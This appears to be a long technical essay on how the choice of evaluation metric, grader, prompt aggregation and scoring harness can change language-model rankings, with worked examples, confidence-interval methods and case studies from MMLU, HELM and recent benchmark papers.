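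These last two figures are rough. On the first dataset, only about 24 pairs were that close, and people had rated just 100 summaries per system. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings, since Wei and Jia found that a metric can be more accurate than human raters when translation systems are close in quality. Still, a half-point lead in ROUGE was poor evidence of a better summariser.

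A high system-level correlation with human judgement can justify trusting a metric's ranking of new models if the gaps between their scores are as large as those in the validation study and their outputs resemble the ones it covered. Neither condition holds when two instruction-tuned models score one point apart and one gives much wordier answers.

### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

Correlation also works badly at the item level, because people often give two outputs the same rating. If every output in a group gets the same rating, the usual coefficients are undefined. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that leaving out such groups can distort a comparison. The metric MaTESe had a higher average correlation with human ratings than Metric-X (0.281 to 0.270), but its average covered only 773 source segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 segments,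 Metric-X had the higher average (0.296 to 0.281).

Their alternative, pairwise accuracy, looks at every pair of outputs. The metric gets a pair right if it puts the two outputs in the same order as people do, or if both the metric and the people rate them as equal:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Metrics with continuous scores almost never produce exact ties. Tie calibration therefore counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, ε. A program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

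Suppose people rate three outputs 3, 3 and 1, and the metric scores them 0.62, 0.58 and 0.10. Without a tie threshold, the metric ranks both good outputs above the bad one but also ranks one good output above the other, though people rated them equally, so it gets 2 of 3 pairs right. With a threshold of 0.061, the difference of 0.04 between the good outputs counts as a tie, and all 3 pairs are right.

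The ties that the threshold creates don't produce a consistent ranking. With ε at 0.061, a score of 0.50 ties with 0.55 and 0.55 ties with 0.60, but 0.50 loses to 0.60. A threshold chosen on one dataset may also fail on another. Deutsch and colleagues found that thresholds carried over fairly well between two years of English-to-German data but poorly for Chinese-to-English data.

Pairwise accuracy also has no fixed chance level. On the English-to-German data, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 0.534, while the best real metric scored 0.605. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how close a metric's scores are to human scores, either. If people give every output a 1 and the metric gives every output a 3, the metric's pairwise accuracy is perfect.

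### Twenty tasks in English and Swedish

Doostmohammadi and colleagues used this measure to test metrics on instruction-tuned models. They took 15 items from each of 20 English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate all 300 into Swedish. They trained three pretrained models (LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and GPT-SW3 with 6.7 billion) on English instructions, Swedish instructions or a mixture. They tested the models trained on one language in that language and those trained on the mixture in both, giving 12 configurations.

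Three bilingual annotators, who could see the reference answers, rated each output's correctness from 1 to 3. The human score was the majority rating, or 2 if all three differed. At least two annotators agreed on 93.5% of the outputs.

The researchers tested ROUGE-L, GPT-4 with and without the references, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words using a language model's numerical representations of them. They set one threshold per metric across all tasks, because a separate threshold for a task where people gave only ties could have made every pair a tie. For ROUGE-L in English, it was 0.061. These are the pairwise accuracies:

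| Metric | English, short answers | English, long answers | English, all | Swedish, short answers | Swedish, long answers | Swedish, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with references | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 without references | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

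On short English answers, ROUGE-L agreed with human judgement nearly as well as GPT-4 with reference answers did, and it was much cheaper. For many of their tasks, this supports Wang and colleagues' choice of ROUGE-L, but the metric did badly where the possible labels share words.

No metric did well on long answers. On the English tasks, people gave tied ratings to about 56% of pairs on average, so a metric that always predicted a tie would score roughly 0.56. If ties are about as common among long answers, only GPT-4 with references beat that score, and only slightly. Doostmohammadi and colleagues call BERTScore's 0.54 a strong result, which seems generous.

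Reference answers helped GPT-4 score outputs mainly by making it stricter. Of the outputs that people had rated 1, it also rated 88% as 1 with references, compared with only 65% without them. However, references can make it too strict when many answers would be acceptable, as with titles.

In Swedish, ROUGE-L's overall accuracy fell by 0.05, perhaps because the models more often used a synonym of the expected label. GPT-4 with references did about as well as in English. Without references, it did slightly worse on short answers and better on long ones, so these results don't show a general weakness in Swedish. (The paper's text gives drops of 0.074 for ROUGE-L and 0.044 for GPT-4 without references, which are close to the drops on short answers alone.)

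In the same study, GPT-4's average correctness rating across the 12 configurations differed from the human average by only 1.3 points out of 100. But GPT-4 and the human raters ranked two versions of the smaller LLaMA 2 model differently on the English test. People gave the model 40 points after English training and 41 after mixed training, while GPT-4 gave it 44 and 43. With 300 items, neither one-point difference is meaningful.

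### Newer graders

Later studies of question answering have mostly confirmed that model graders given reference answers agree with people much better than string comparison does. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared several metrics with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. The average item-level correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B as a grader. Exact match could not distinguish Llama 3.1 70B's right answers from its wrong ones, because none in the sample matched a reference exactly. In some cases, the model had written "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5".

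The grader's agreement with people varied by type of answer. The correlation was 1.00 for dates (only 16 answers), 0.90 for numbers and 0.35 for occupations (72 answers). When the reference was "actor" and a model listed five professions, including actor, the grader accepted the answer and the human annotator rejected it. Agreement also varied by model, from 0.72 on Mixtral 8x7B's answers to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B's. Ho and colleagues had removed 39 of the 200 sampled questions because the reference was wrong, so a grader would probably do worse on the full datasets.

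The pattern also holds in 2026. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, exact match and F1 had correlations below 0.5 with human ratings, while a Gemini grader reached 0.86. *ListQA* (2026) tested a grader on answers in list form from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. The grader agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list entries, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure similar to Scott's pi) of 0.79. When the researchers combined the entries into a score for each answer, the correlation with human scores was 0.965. The grader scored all three models slightly too low, an error that has little effect on a ranking.

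A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a grader's individual verdicts match people's. Of the 54 graders in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those passed a test of whether their kappa was in the range of human annotators'.

Agreement is much lower when graders choose between two replies without a reference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five current graders with people's votes on about 4,000 pairs of replies from nine systems. The median kappa on single verdicts was 0.22. Two graders still ranked the systems almost as the voters did, each ordering 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently (a tau of 0.889). Two others each ordered 6 pairs differently, and the fifth ordered 15 differently.

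Those rankings covered only nine systems, too few to show whether a grader's disagreements with the voters were random or systematic. Every grader's tau was within the range that random disagreements would produce. More comparisons would average out random disagreements, but not a grader's consistent preference for one company's models.

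## How a change of metric can reverse a ranking

A change of metric that moves every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, just as a shared bias does. For two models to swap places, the change has to affect them differently, and by more than the gap between them. Suppose model A leads model B by *g* points, and a switch of metric changes their scores by $d_A$ and $d_B$. B overtakes A only if

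$$d_B - d_A > g.$$

The average change in score across models is a poor guide to changes in rank. Hugging Face's switch to Math-Verify raised mathematics scores by less than 5 points on average but replaced the entire top 20, because some model families gained far more than others.

### Unequal format compliance

Suppose an evaluator gives credit only if a parser finds an answer in the reply and that answer is right. If *c* is the share of replies with a parseable answer and *a* is the accuracy on those replies, the strict score is *c* × *a*. Two models might have these results:

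| Model | Parseable replies (*c*) | Accuracy on them (*a*) | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.638 |

A leads by almost 3 points, although B was more accurate on the replies that the parser could read. A lenient grader that can read every reply also credits the correct answers that the parser missed. If each model is as accurate on its unparseable replies as on the rest, the lenient scores are 0.70 for A and 0.85 for B.

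That assumption could be wrong, because a model may break the format mostly on hard questions, for example by running out of tokens before it reaches an answer. But B can still take the lead if it is less accurate on its unparseable replies than on the rest. If *u* is its accuracy on the unparseable replies, its lenient score is 0.6375 + 0.25*u*, which is higher than A's 0.70 when *u* is above 0.25.

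Excluding unparseable replies from the total also gives 0.70 and 0.85, and the evaluator doesn't have to grade them. However, under this rule a model can raise its score by giving unparseable replies to questions it would have got wrong. An evaluator who excludes replies should at least report *c* beside the score.

The public leaderboard for *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) is a probable example. This Stanford benchmark covers question answering, mathematics, law, medicine and translation, and Liang and colleagues warned that its scoring is strict about format. For some tasks, they told GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 that it was "critical" to follow the format of the solved examples, but models still sometimes lost credit for correct answers in chatty replies. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues thought this was because it followed instructions less well. They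 didn't report format errors separately, so we can't tell whether a lenient grader would have reversed the two. GPT-4 Turbo came first on the medical licensing questions, which fits their explanation because multiple-choice questions leave less room for a chatty answer.

### Exact match and uneven accuracy

Even if every reply is parseable, exact match can produce a different order from a metric that gives partial credit. Let *p* be a model's token accuracy, the share of an answer's tokens that it gets right. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is $p^L$. This rises with *p*, so if *p* is the same for every item in a task, exact match and token accuracy rank the models identically on that task. They can still disagree about an average over tasks, as in this example with ten-token answers:

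| Metric | Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Token accuracy | B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Exact match | A | 0.904 | 0.107 | 0.506 |
| Exact match | B | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

A is better on task 1 and B is better on task 2 under both metrics. But switching from token accuracy to exact match widens A's lead on task 1 from 9 points to 56, and B's lead on task 2 only from 10 to 24. The curve $p^L$ gets steeper as *p* rises, so of two models with the same average token accuracy, the one with more uneven results has the higher average exact match.

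The same reversal can occur within a single dataset if its items differ in difficulty, since the two tasks could be its easy and hard halves.

The result depends on the errors being independent. At the opposite extreme, a model gets either every token of an answer right or every token wrong. Exact match then equals token accuracy, and B keeps its lead of 0.900 to 0.895. Real models presumably fall between these extremes.

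In multiple-choice accuracy, an item scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same probabilities without a cut-off. For each item, it sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). These sums are then averaged over items, so lower is better. Suppose that on two-option items, model A always gives the right option a probability of 0.51, while model B gives it 0.95 on 80% of the items and 0.10 on the rest. A has the better accuracy, 100% to 80%, but B has the better Brier score, 0.33 to 0.48.

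### Emergent abilities

The curve $p^L$ is also central to a dispute about how abilities appear as models get larger. Researchers had called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these sudden jumps in performance come mostly from the choice of metric.

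Suppose token accuracy rises steadily through a family of five models: 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99. Exact match on ten-token answers is then 0.006, 0.028, 0.107, 0.349 and 0.904, which looks like an ability that appears suddenly near the end. A small test exaggerates the jump, because with 100 items the weakest model would score zero more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test items, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% appeared under either exact match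 or multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that token errors aren't really independent, but treating them as independent reproduced the shape of the published curves.

In these examples the larger model usually leads under both metrics, but the size of the gaps between models depends on the metric. Those gaps can decide which model leads overall when an evaluator averages several tasks.

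Later work found jumps that a smoother metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by Brier score. All three improved markedly only after the pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen below a certain level. Part of the jump may come from models learning to use answer letters. OLMo-7B-0424 stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions long after its cloze score had become informative, and a smoother metric computed from the letters wouldn't reveal what the model already knew.

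*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a jump in accuracy doesn't establish an abrupt change in the model, and looks for such changes with internal measurements instead. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues never said evaluators should stop using exact match. Someone who needs a completely correct ten-digit number has good reason to use exact match. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

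### Averaging tasks with different chance levels

Two models can also swap places when the evaluator keeps the same metric on every task and only changes how to average the results. Suppose one task has two options per item and another has ten. Blind guessing scores 0.50 on the first and 0.10 on the second. Chance correction rescales each score *s* on a task with *k* options so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

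$$s' = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

| Score | Model | Two options | Ten options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| Raw | B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.610 |
| Corrected | A | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| Corrected | B | 0.200 | 0.578 | 0.389 |

Model B has the higher raw average, but model A has the higher average after the correction. The correction can't change the order of the models on either task, but it doubles gaps on the two-option task and multiplies gaps on the ten-option task by only 1.11. A's advantage on the two-option task therefore has more weight in the corrected average.

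The correction reverses the blind-guessing formula that Raman and colleagues used. If a model knows some share of the answers and guesses the rest, its corrected score is, on average, that share. Wei and colleagues reported average scores for FLAN of 78.3% on RTE, which has two options, and 77.4% on OpenBookQA, which has four. After correction, these become 0.57 and 0.70, so FLAN was much further above chance on OpenBookQA.

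But models don't always guess at random. If the options contain clues, a model can score above 1/*k* without the knowledge being tested, and the corrected score is too high. If some replies can't be parsed, a model can score below 1/*k* even if it can answer many of the questions correctly, and its corrected score may be negative. The correction is easiest to defend with rank classification, which always returns one of the options, on datasets with few usable clues.

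### Mean win rate

Chance correction doesn't help when the tasks use different metrics. HELM Lite uses exact match for some tasks, F1 for others and BLEU for translation, and Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average such different metrics, although a plain average is easy to understand. They ranked models by mean win rate instead, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. With *n* models and *m* tasks, model *i* gets

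$$W_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \frac{\text{number of models that } i \text{ beats on task } t}{n-1}.$$

Mean win rate depends only on the order of models within each task, so the metrics needn't share a scale. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), if there are no ties, it ranks models exactly as a Borda count does when each task is treated as a ballot. A Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate 0 points for last place on a ballot, 1 for the place above, and so on.

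As Liang and colleagues warned, a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. The order of two models can depend on this too:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.52 | – | 0.11 |

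When the evaluator compares only A and B, A wins two of the three tasks. Adding C and D puts B ahead, although A's and B's scores have not changed. B still scores slightly below A on the first two tasks, but it scores above C and D there, while A scores below all three other models on task 3. On the raw average, B leads by 0.687 to 0.667 with or without C and D.

Mean win rate also gives a model as much credit for winning by 0.1 points as for winning by 30. One advantage is that a developer can't gain much by making a model extremely good at a few tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking. They assumed that training on a dataset would put the model first on it and leave its other scores unchanged. For 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, the median was 44.5 subjects under mean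 win rate and 16 under the plain average.

Another option is to rank models by their weakest task. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) applied this rule to 54 models on HELM Lite and found that the top five had no model in common with the top five by average score. On HELM Capabilities, a newer set of five tests, the top fives under the two rules shared four models. The HELM Lite result may be partly due to its mix of metrics. BLEU scores are usually much lower than accuracies, so unless the scores were rescaled first, translation was probably the weakest task for many of the models.

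*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the original HELM, argues that it is right not to have a single ranking, because models involve trade-offs. One model is usually better on some measures and worse on others, so the choice depends on what the user values. The HELM software went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page, but the same choice arises on any leaderboard that combines several tasks.

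### One score from many prompts

An evaluator who tries several wordings of a prompt has to combine the results. Wei and colleagues reported two summaries for FLAN. One is the mean score over up to ten templates, which estimates how well the model does with a typical instruction. The other is the test score of the template that did best on development data, which estimates how well the model could do for a user who has labelled examples to help choose a prompt.

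*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports T0's median score over all prompts and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. The T0 team declined to select a prompt on validation data, because this uses information about the held-out task and so isn't truly zero-shot. They compared T0's median with GPT-3's published score from a single prompt, which they believed was the best its developers had found by manual tuning. If so, the comparison favoured GPT-3, which makes T0's good results more convincing.

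Whether FLAN beats GPT-3 on CB, a small entailment dataset, depends on whether FLAN is scored by its average across prompt templates or by its best development template. GPT-3 scored 82.1% with 32 solved examples in its prompt. Without any examples, FLAN averaged 64.1%, 18 points lower, but scored 83.9% with its best development template, 1.8 points higher. On 56 items, that lead is a single answer. When FLAN also got solved examples, its average rose to 82.6% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4, so the choice between the two scores mattered much less.

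The median and the mean can also rank models differently. Suppose model A scores 0.80 with three prompts and 0.10 with two others, while model B scores 0.60 with all five. A leads on the median and on the best prompt, 0.80 to 0.60, but B leads on the mean, 0.60 to 0.52. Reporting the interquartile range, 0.70 for A and 0 for B, alerts readers to A's very low scores, which its median does not reflect.

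Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that the summary should depend on the purpose of the test. They suggested the best prompt for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average for the developers of a general model. For a product such as a chatbot, they proposed a combined score that lowers the best result if the average is far below it:

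$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr).$$

In the example above, A's combined score is 0.80 × 0.72, or 0.576, and B's is 0.60.

One study tested 16 open instruction-tuned models with an average of more than 175 verified prompt wordings per task. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 0.74 when each was scored on its best prompt, but their averages across all wordings were only 0.17 and 0.15. Across a set of simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA were competitive with those based on T5 when scored on their best prompts, but tended to have lower averages because they gave almost no correct answers with many of the wordings. Some of these failures may be format errors, but the summaries don't separate them from wrong answers.

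When many prompts are compared, the best score is partly due to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each wording on 100 items. If 200 wordings all had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best would have an expected score of about 73%. Wordings tested on the same items share much of their sampling error, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on new items.

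In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three models on five random samples of items to measure how often the best prompt changed. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, Mistral 7B had a different best prompt in each sample. Phi-3-mini had three different best prompts, although its full rankings agreed quite well from sample to sample (an average rank correlation of 0.82). Bad prompts consistently ranked low, but the order of the good ones was largely noise.

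### Telling a reversal from sampling error

Model rankings are subject to the same kind of noise. When an evaluator rescores saved outputs and two models change places, the reversal holds for those outputs but might not recur on new items of the same kind, particularly if the models were close under either metric.

A paired confidence interval helps to settle this, because it compares the two models item by item. Let $d_i$ be A's score on item *i* minus B's, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of these differences over *n* items. An approximate 95% interval for A's lead is

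$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

If every item is right or wrong, only the items on which the models differ contribute to the lead. Suppose A alone is right on a share *v* of the items and B alone on a share *w*. Then

$$\bar d = v - w, \qquad s_d^2 = v + w - (v - w)^2.$$

If the test in the compliance example has 2,000 items, A gets 1,330 right under strict scoring and B gets 1,275. If A alone is right on 300 items and B alone on 245, the paired interval for A's lead of 2.75 percentage points runs from 0.5 to 5.0. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would widen the interval to between -0.2 and 5.7, leaving the order in doubt. The paired interval is narrower because both models find many of the same items easy or hard, and this shared variation cancels out in the differences.

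Under lenient scoring, A gets 1,400 right and B gets 1,700. If A alone is right on 200 and B alone on 500, B leads by 15 points, with an interval from 12.5 to 17.5. Both intervals exclude zero and they have opposite signs, so this is good evidence of a true reversal.

The chance-correction example is much less certain. Suppose each task has 1,000 items and the models differ on 40% of them. B's raw lead is 1.0 point, give or take 2.7, and A's corrected lead is 3.3 points, give or take 4.4. Both intervals include zero. The evaluator would need roughly 7,500 items per task to establish B's raw lead at the same confidence level.

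Sometimes A's lead is clear under one metric while B's lead under the other could be noise. The evaluator then hasn't shown a reversal, but can still test whether changing the metric favours B by calculating A's lead on each item under both metrics, subtracting one from the other, and applying the same formula to the differences. If the resulting interval excludes zero, the change affects the two models differently, even if it's unclear which one leads under the new metric.

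No simple formula gives a confidence interval for a mean win rate or a median over prompts, so researchers often use the bootstrap instead. A program draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the models' results on each item together, and recalculates the win rate or median. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between two models gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

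McNemar's test is closely related to the paired interval. It checks whether the items answered correctly on only one side of a comparison are split more unevenly between the two sides than chance would explain. Mizrahi and colleagues used it to compare four OpenAI models' scores on the original prompts with their scores on the best rewording found, and 26 of 40 differences were significant. However, the ordinary test doesn't account for the search through many wordings, so some of those differences may be smaller than they look.

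These intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of items. HELM Lite draws its solved examples with one random seed, while the original benchmark used three, and Liang and colleagues accepted that this makes individual results more variable. An interval calculated from a single run does not include that variation.

*Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) notes that different subsets of a benchmark's tasks produce different winners. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily fix this, because tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and scoring methods. If ten tasks all use the same strict parser, a model that often breaks the required format will probably lose points on all ten.

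## How far rankings move when only the scoring changes

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets in its developers' tests but trailed it by 32.3 to 45.0 in the test by Wang and colleagues. A change of scoring may have caused the reversal, but much else differed between the tests:

| | Test by T0's developers | Test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Most probable listed option | ROUGE-L on written answers |
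| Tasks | 11 datasets from 4 task types | 119 English tasks from 12 categories |
| Prompts | Templates in the style of T0's training | Task definitions in another style |
| Solved examples | None | Two |
| GPT-3's scores | Published, from one prompt per dataset | From OpenAI's API, on 20 items per task |

The prompt alone can change T0's score a lot. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0's median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when the researchers removed the instructions from the prompts and kept the same scoring rule.

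Both sets of tasks include RTE, CB, ANLI, COPA and Winogrande, so an evaluator could do a cleaner test by running both models on those datasets with the same prompts and scoring each model both ways.

Later comparisons control more of these differences, and most report Kendall's tau (τ) between two rankings. If no models tie, the share of model pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means a quarter of the pairs changed order.

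### Three ways to score MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower there on MMLU than in its developers' paper. The leaderboard used a harness, a program that runs benchmarks, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares that program with two others:

- The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.
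- HELM has the model generate its answer and checks whether it is the right letter. If the model's most probable next token is some other word, it gets no credit.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, with the letter followed by the option's text.

All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt. These are the scores of eight pretrained models, in percent:

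| Model | Original: letters | HELM: generated letter | Harness: letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B leads LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points when scored with the harness but trails it by 7.8 points when scored with the original code. Switching between those two programs changes the order of 5 of the 28 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.64. Switching between the original code and HELM changes the order of only two pairs, and all the models in those pairs score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

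The harness also narrows the gap between models' scores. LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower than with the original code, while the three weakest models score 7 to 10 points higher. This resembles the OLMES result, where weak pretrained models did better when the evaluator scored the text of the answers instead of their letters.

The prompts weren't quite identical. The harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. The models also weren't instruction-tuned, so the results might not carry over to models that are.

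EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models. Hugging Face says the leaderboard went on to evaluate over 11,000 models. But MMLU scores from different sources remained hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives this as the reason for a new leaderboard, which uses standardised prompts and publishes every prompt and prediction.

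### Moves of up to eight places

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily small changes could alter the MMLU ranking of 11 models, including both pretrained and chat versions. The researchers changed the order of the answer options, their labels, the prompt and the scoring method, and some models moved by as many as eight places.

Alzahrani and colleagues compared lettered prompts, cloze prompts and hybrid scoring. Hybrid scoring lists the options in the prompt, as FLAN did, and compares the length-normalised probabilities of their text. Switching from lettered prompts to hybrid scoring changes only the scoring, while switching to cloze prompts also removes the options from the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid method.

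Some models were much less stable than others. Yi-6b, normally third, fell to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues used cloze scoring or replaced the answer letters with rare symbols. Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b never moved by more than two places. The researchers suspect that the unstable models had adapted too closely to the benchmark's usual style, but they couldn't check this without the training data.

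In one experiment, shuffling the answer options in three MMLU subjects moved Yi-6b from third to ninth of 11 models. This probably exaggerates how unstable the rankings are. The three subjects together contain only about 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, and after the shuffle six of the models were within 5 points of one another. The two strongest models kept their places.

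The agreement figure the paper reports for that test, 0.564, matches plain Kendall's tau, although the paper defines its scale so that the figure should equal the share of pairs in the same order. The accuracies in its table imply that 12 of the 55 pairs swapped, so 78% kept their order.

### Twelve models in 26 configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. Twelve instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions: 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

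In 24 of the 26 configurations, the model saw the options and wrote up to eight tokens, which a parser searched for an option label. These configurations combined four prompt formats with six option orders. The other two used cloze prompts and picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. None of the prompts contained solved examples, and decoding was always greedy.

The reference configuration used a written answer, the labels A to D and the original option order. These are some of the scores, in percent:

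| Model | Reference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-14b | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32b | 79.9 | 38.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 64.1 | 45.8 | 64.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |

On average, the tau between the reference ranking and another configuration's ranking was 0.42, so about 29% of model pairs changed order. The lowest tau was -0.09, so those two rankings were essentially unrelated.

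Eight of the twelve models reached the top three in at least one configuration, and four reached first place:

| Prompt | Configurations | Winner | Lead, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | Gemma4-31b in all | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma4-31b in all | 187–240 |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen3-14b in all | 91–292 |
| Letters, with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma4-31b in 4, Qwen3-14b in 2 | 7–27 |
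| Cloze | 2 | Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b, once each | 1 and 3 |

Leads of 1 and 3 items out of 3,679 don't establish a winner, as Parupudi acknowledges. The leads of 7 to 27 items are also weak evidence, because even a 27-item lead would be within the usual 95% margin of error if the top two models differed on more than about 5% of the items. The wins with digits and with the two plainer letter formats are much more secure.

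Mixtral-8x7b rose from 11th in the reference configuration to first with the cloze prompt because the other models' scores fell more. Its own score fell from 62.9% to 60.5%, while Llama3.3-70b, which came within three items of it, fell from 83.2% to about 60.5%.

Gemma4-31b fell to ninth and tenth with the two cloze prompts, and its low of 31% almost certainly comes from one of them. With the options in their original order, it answered the same 41% of the items correctly in all four written formats, so it scored at least 41% in each.

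Only these two configurations used likelihood, and both hid the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor way to test instruction-tuned models. Excluding these cloze prompts leaves two winners instead of four. The remaining disagreement is real, because switching from letters to digits changed the winner in all six option orders.

### How much of the change comes from scoring

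Parupudi also measured how much accuracy remains when an evaluator varies one choice and keeps the others at the reference setting. An item counts only if the model gets it right in every version. Averaged over the twelve models, 0.60 remained when option order varied, 0.40 when prompt format varied, 0.31 when scoring method varied, and 0.11 when all three varied.

These figures are accuracies, and the average reference accuracy was 0.75. Changing the scoring method therefore preserved about 42% of the answers that had earned credit, compared with 53% for changing the prompt format and 80% for changing the option order.

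Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, and adds that it had the fewest chances to flip an item. It had three versions, compared with four prompt formats and six option orders. However, the result comes mostly from five models:

| Models | Option order | Prompt format | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemma models and Qwen3-32b | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Other seven models | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

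For the other seven, changing the scoring method changed the rankings about as much as changing the prompt format did. Even for the first five, the 0.18 isn't due to scoring alone, because the cloze prompts also removed the answer options. Hybrid scoring, which keeps the options in the prompt, would have helped to separate the two effects.

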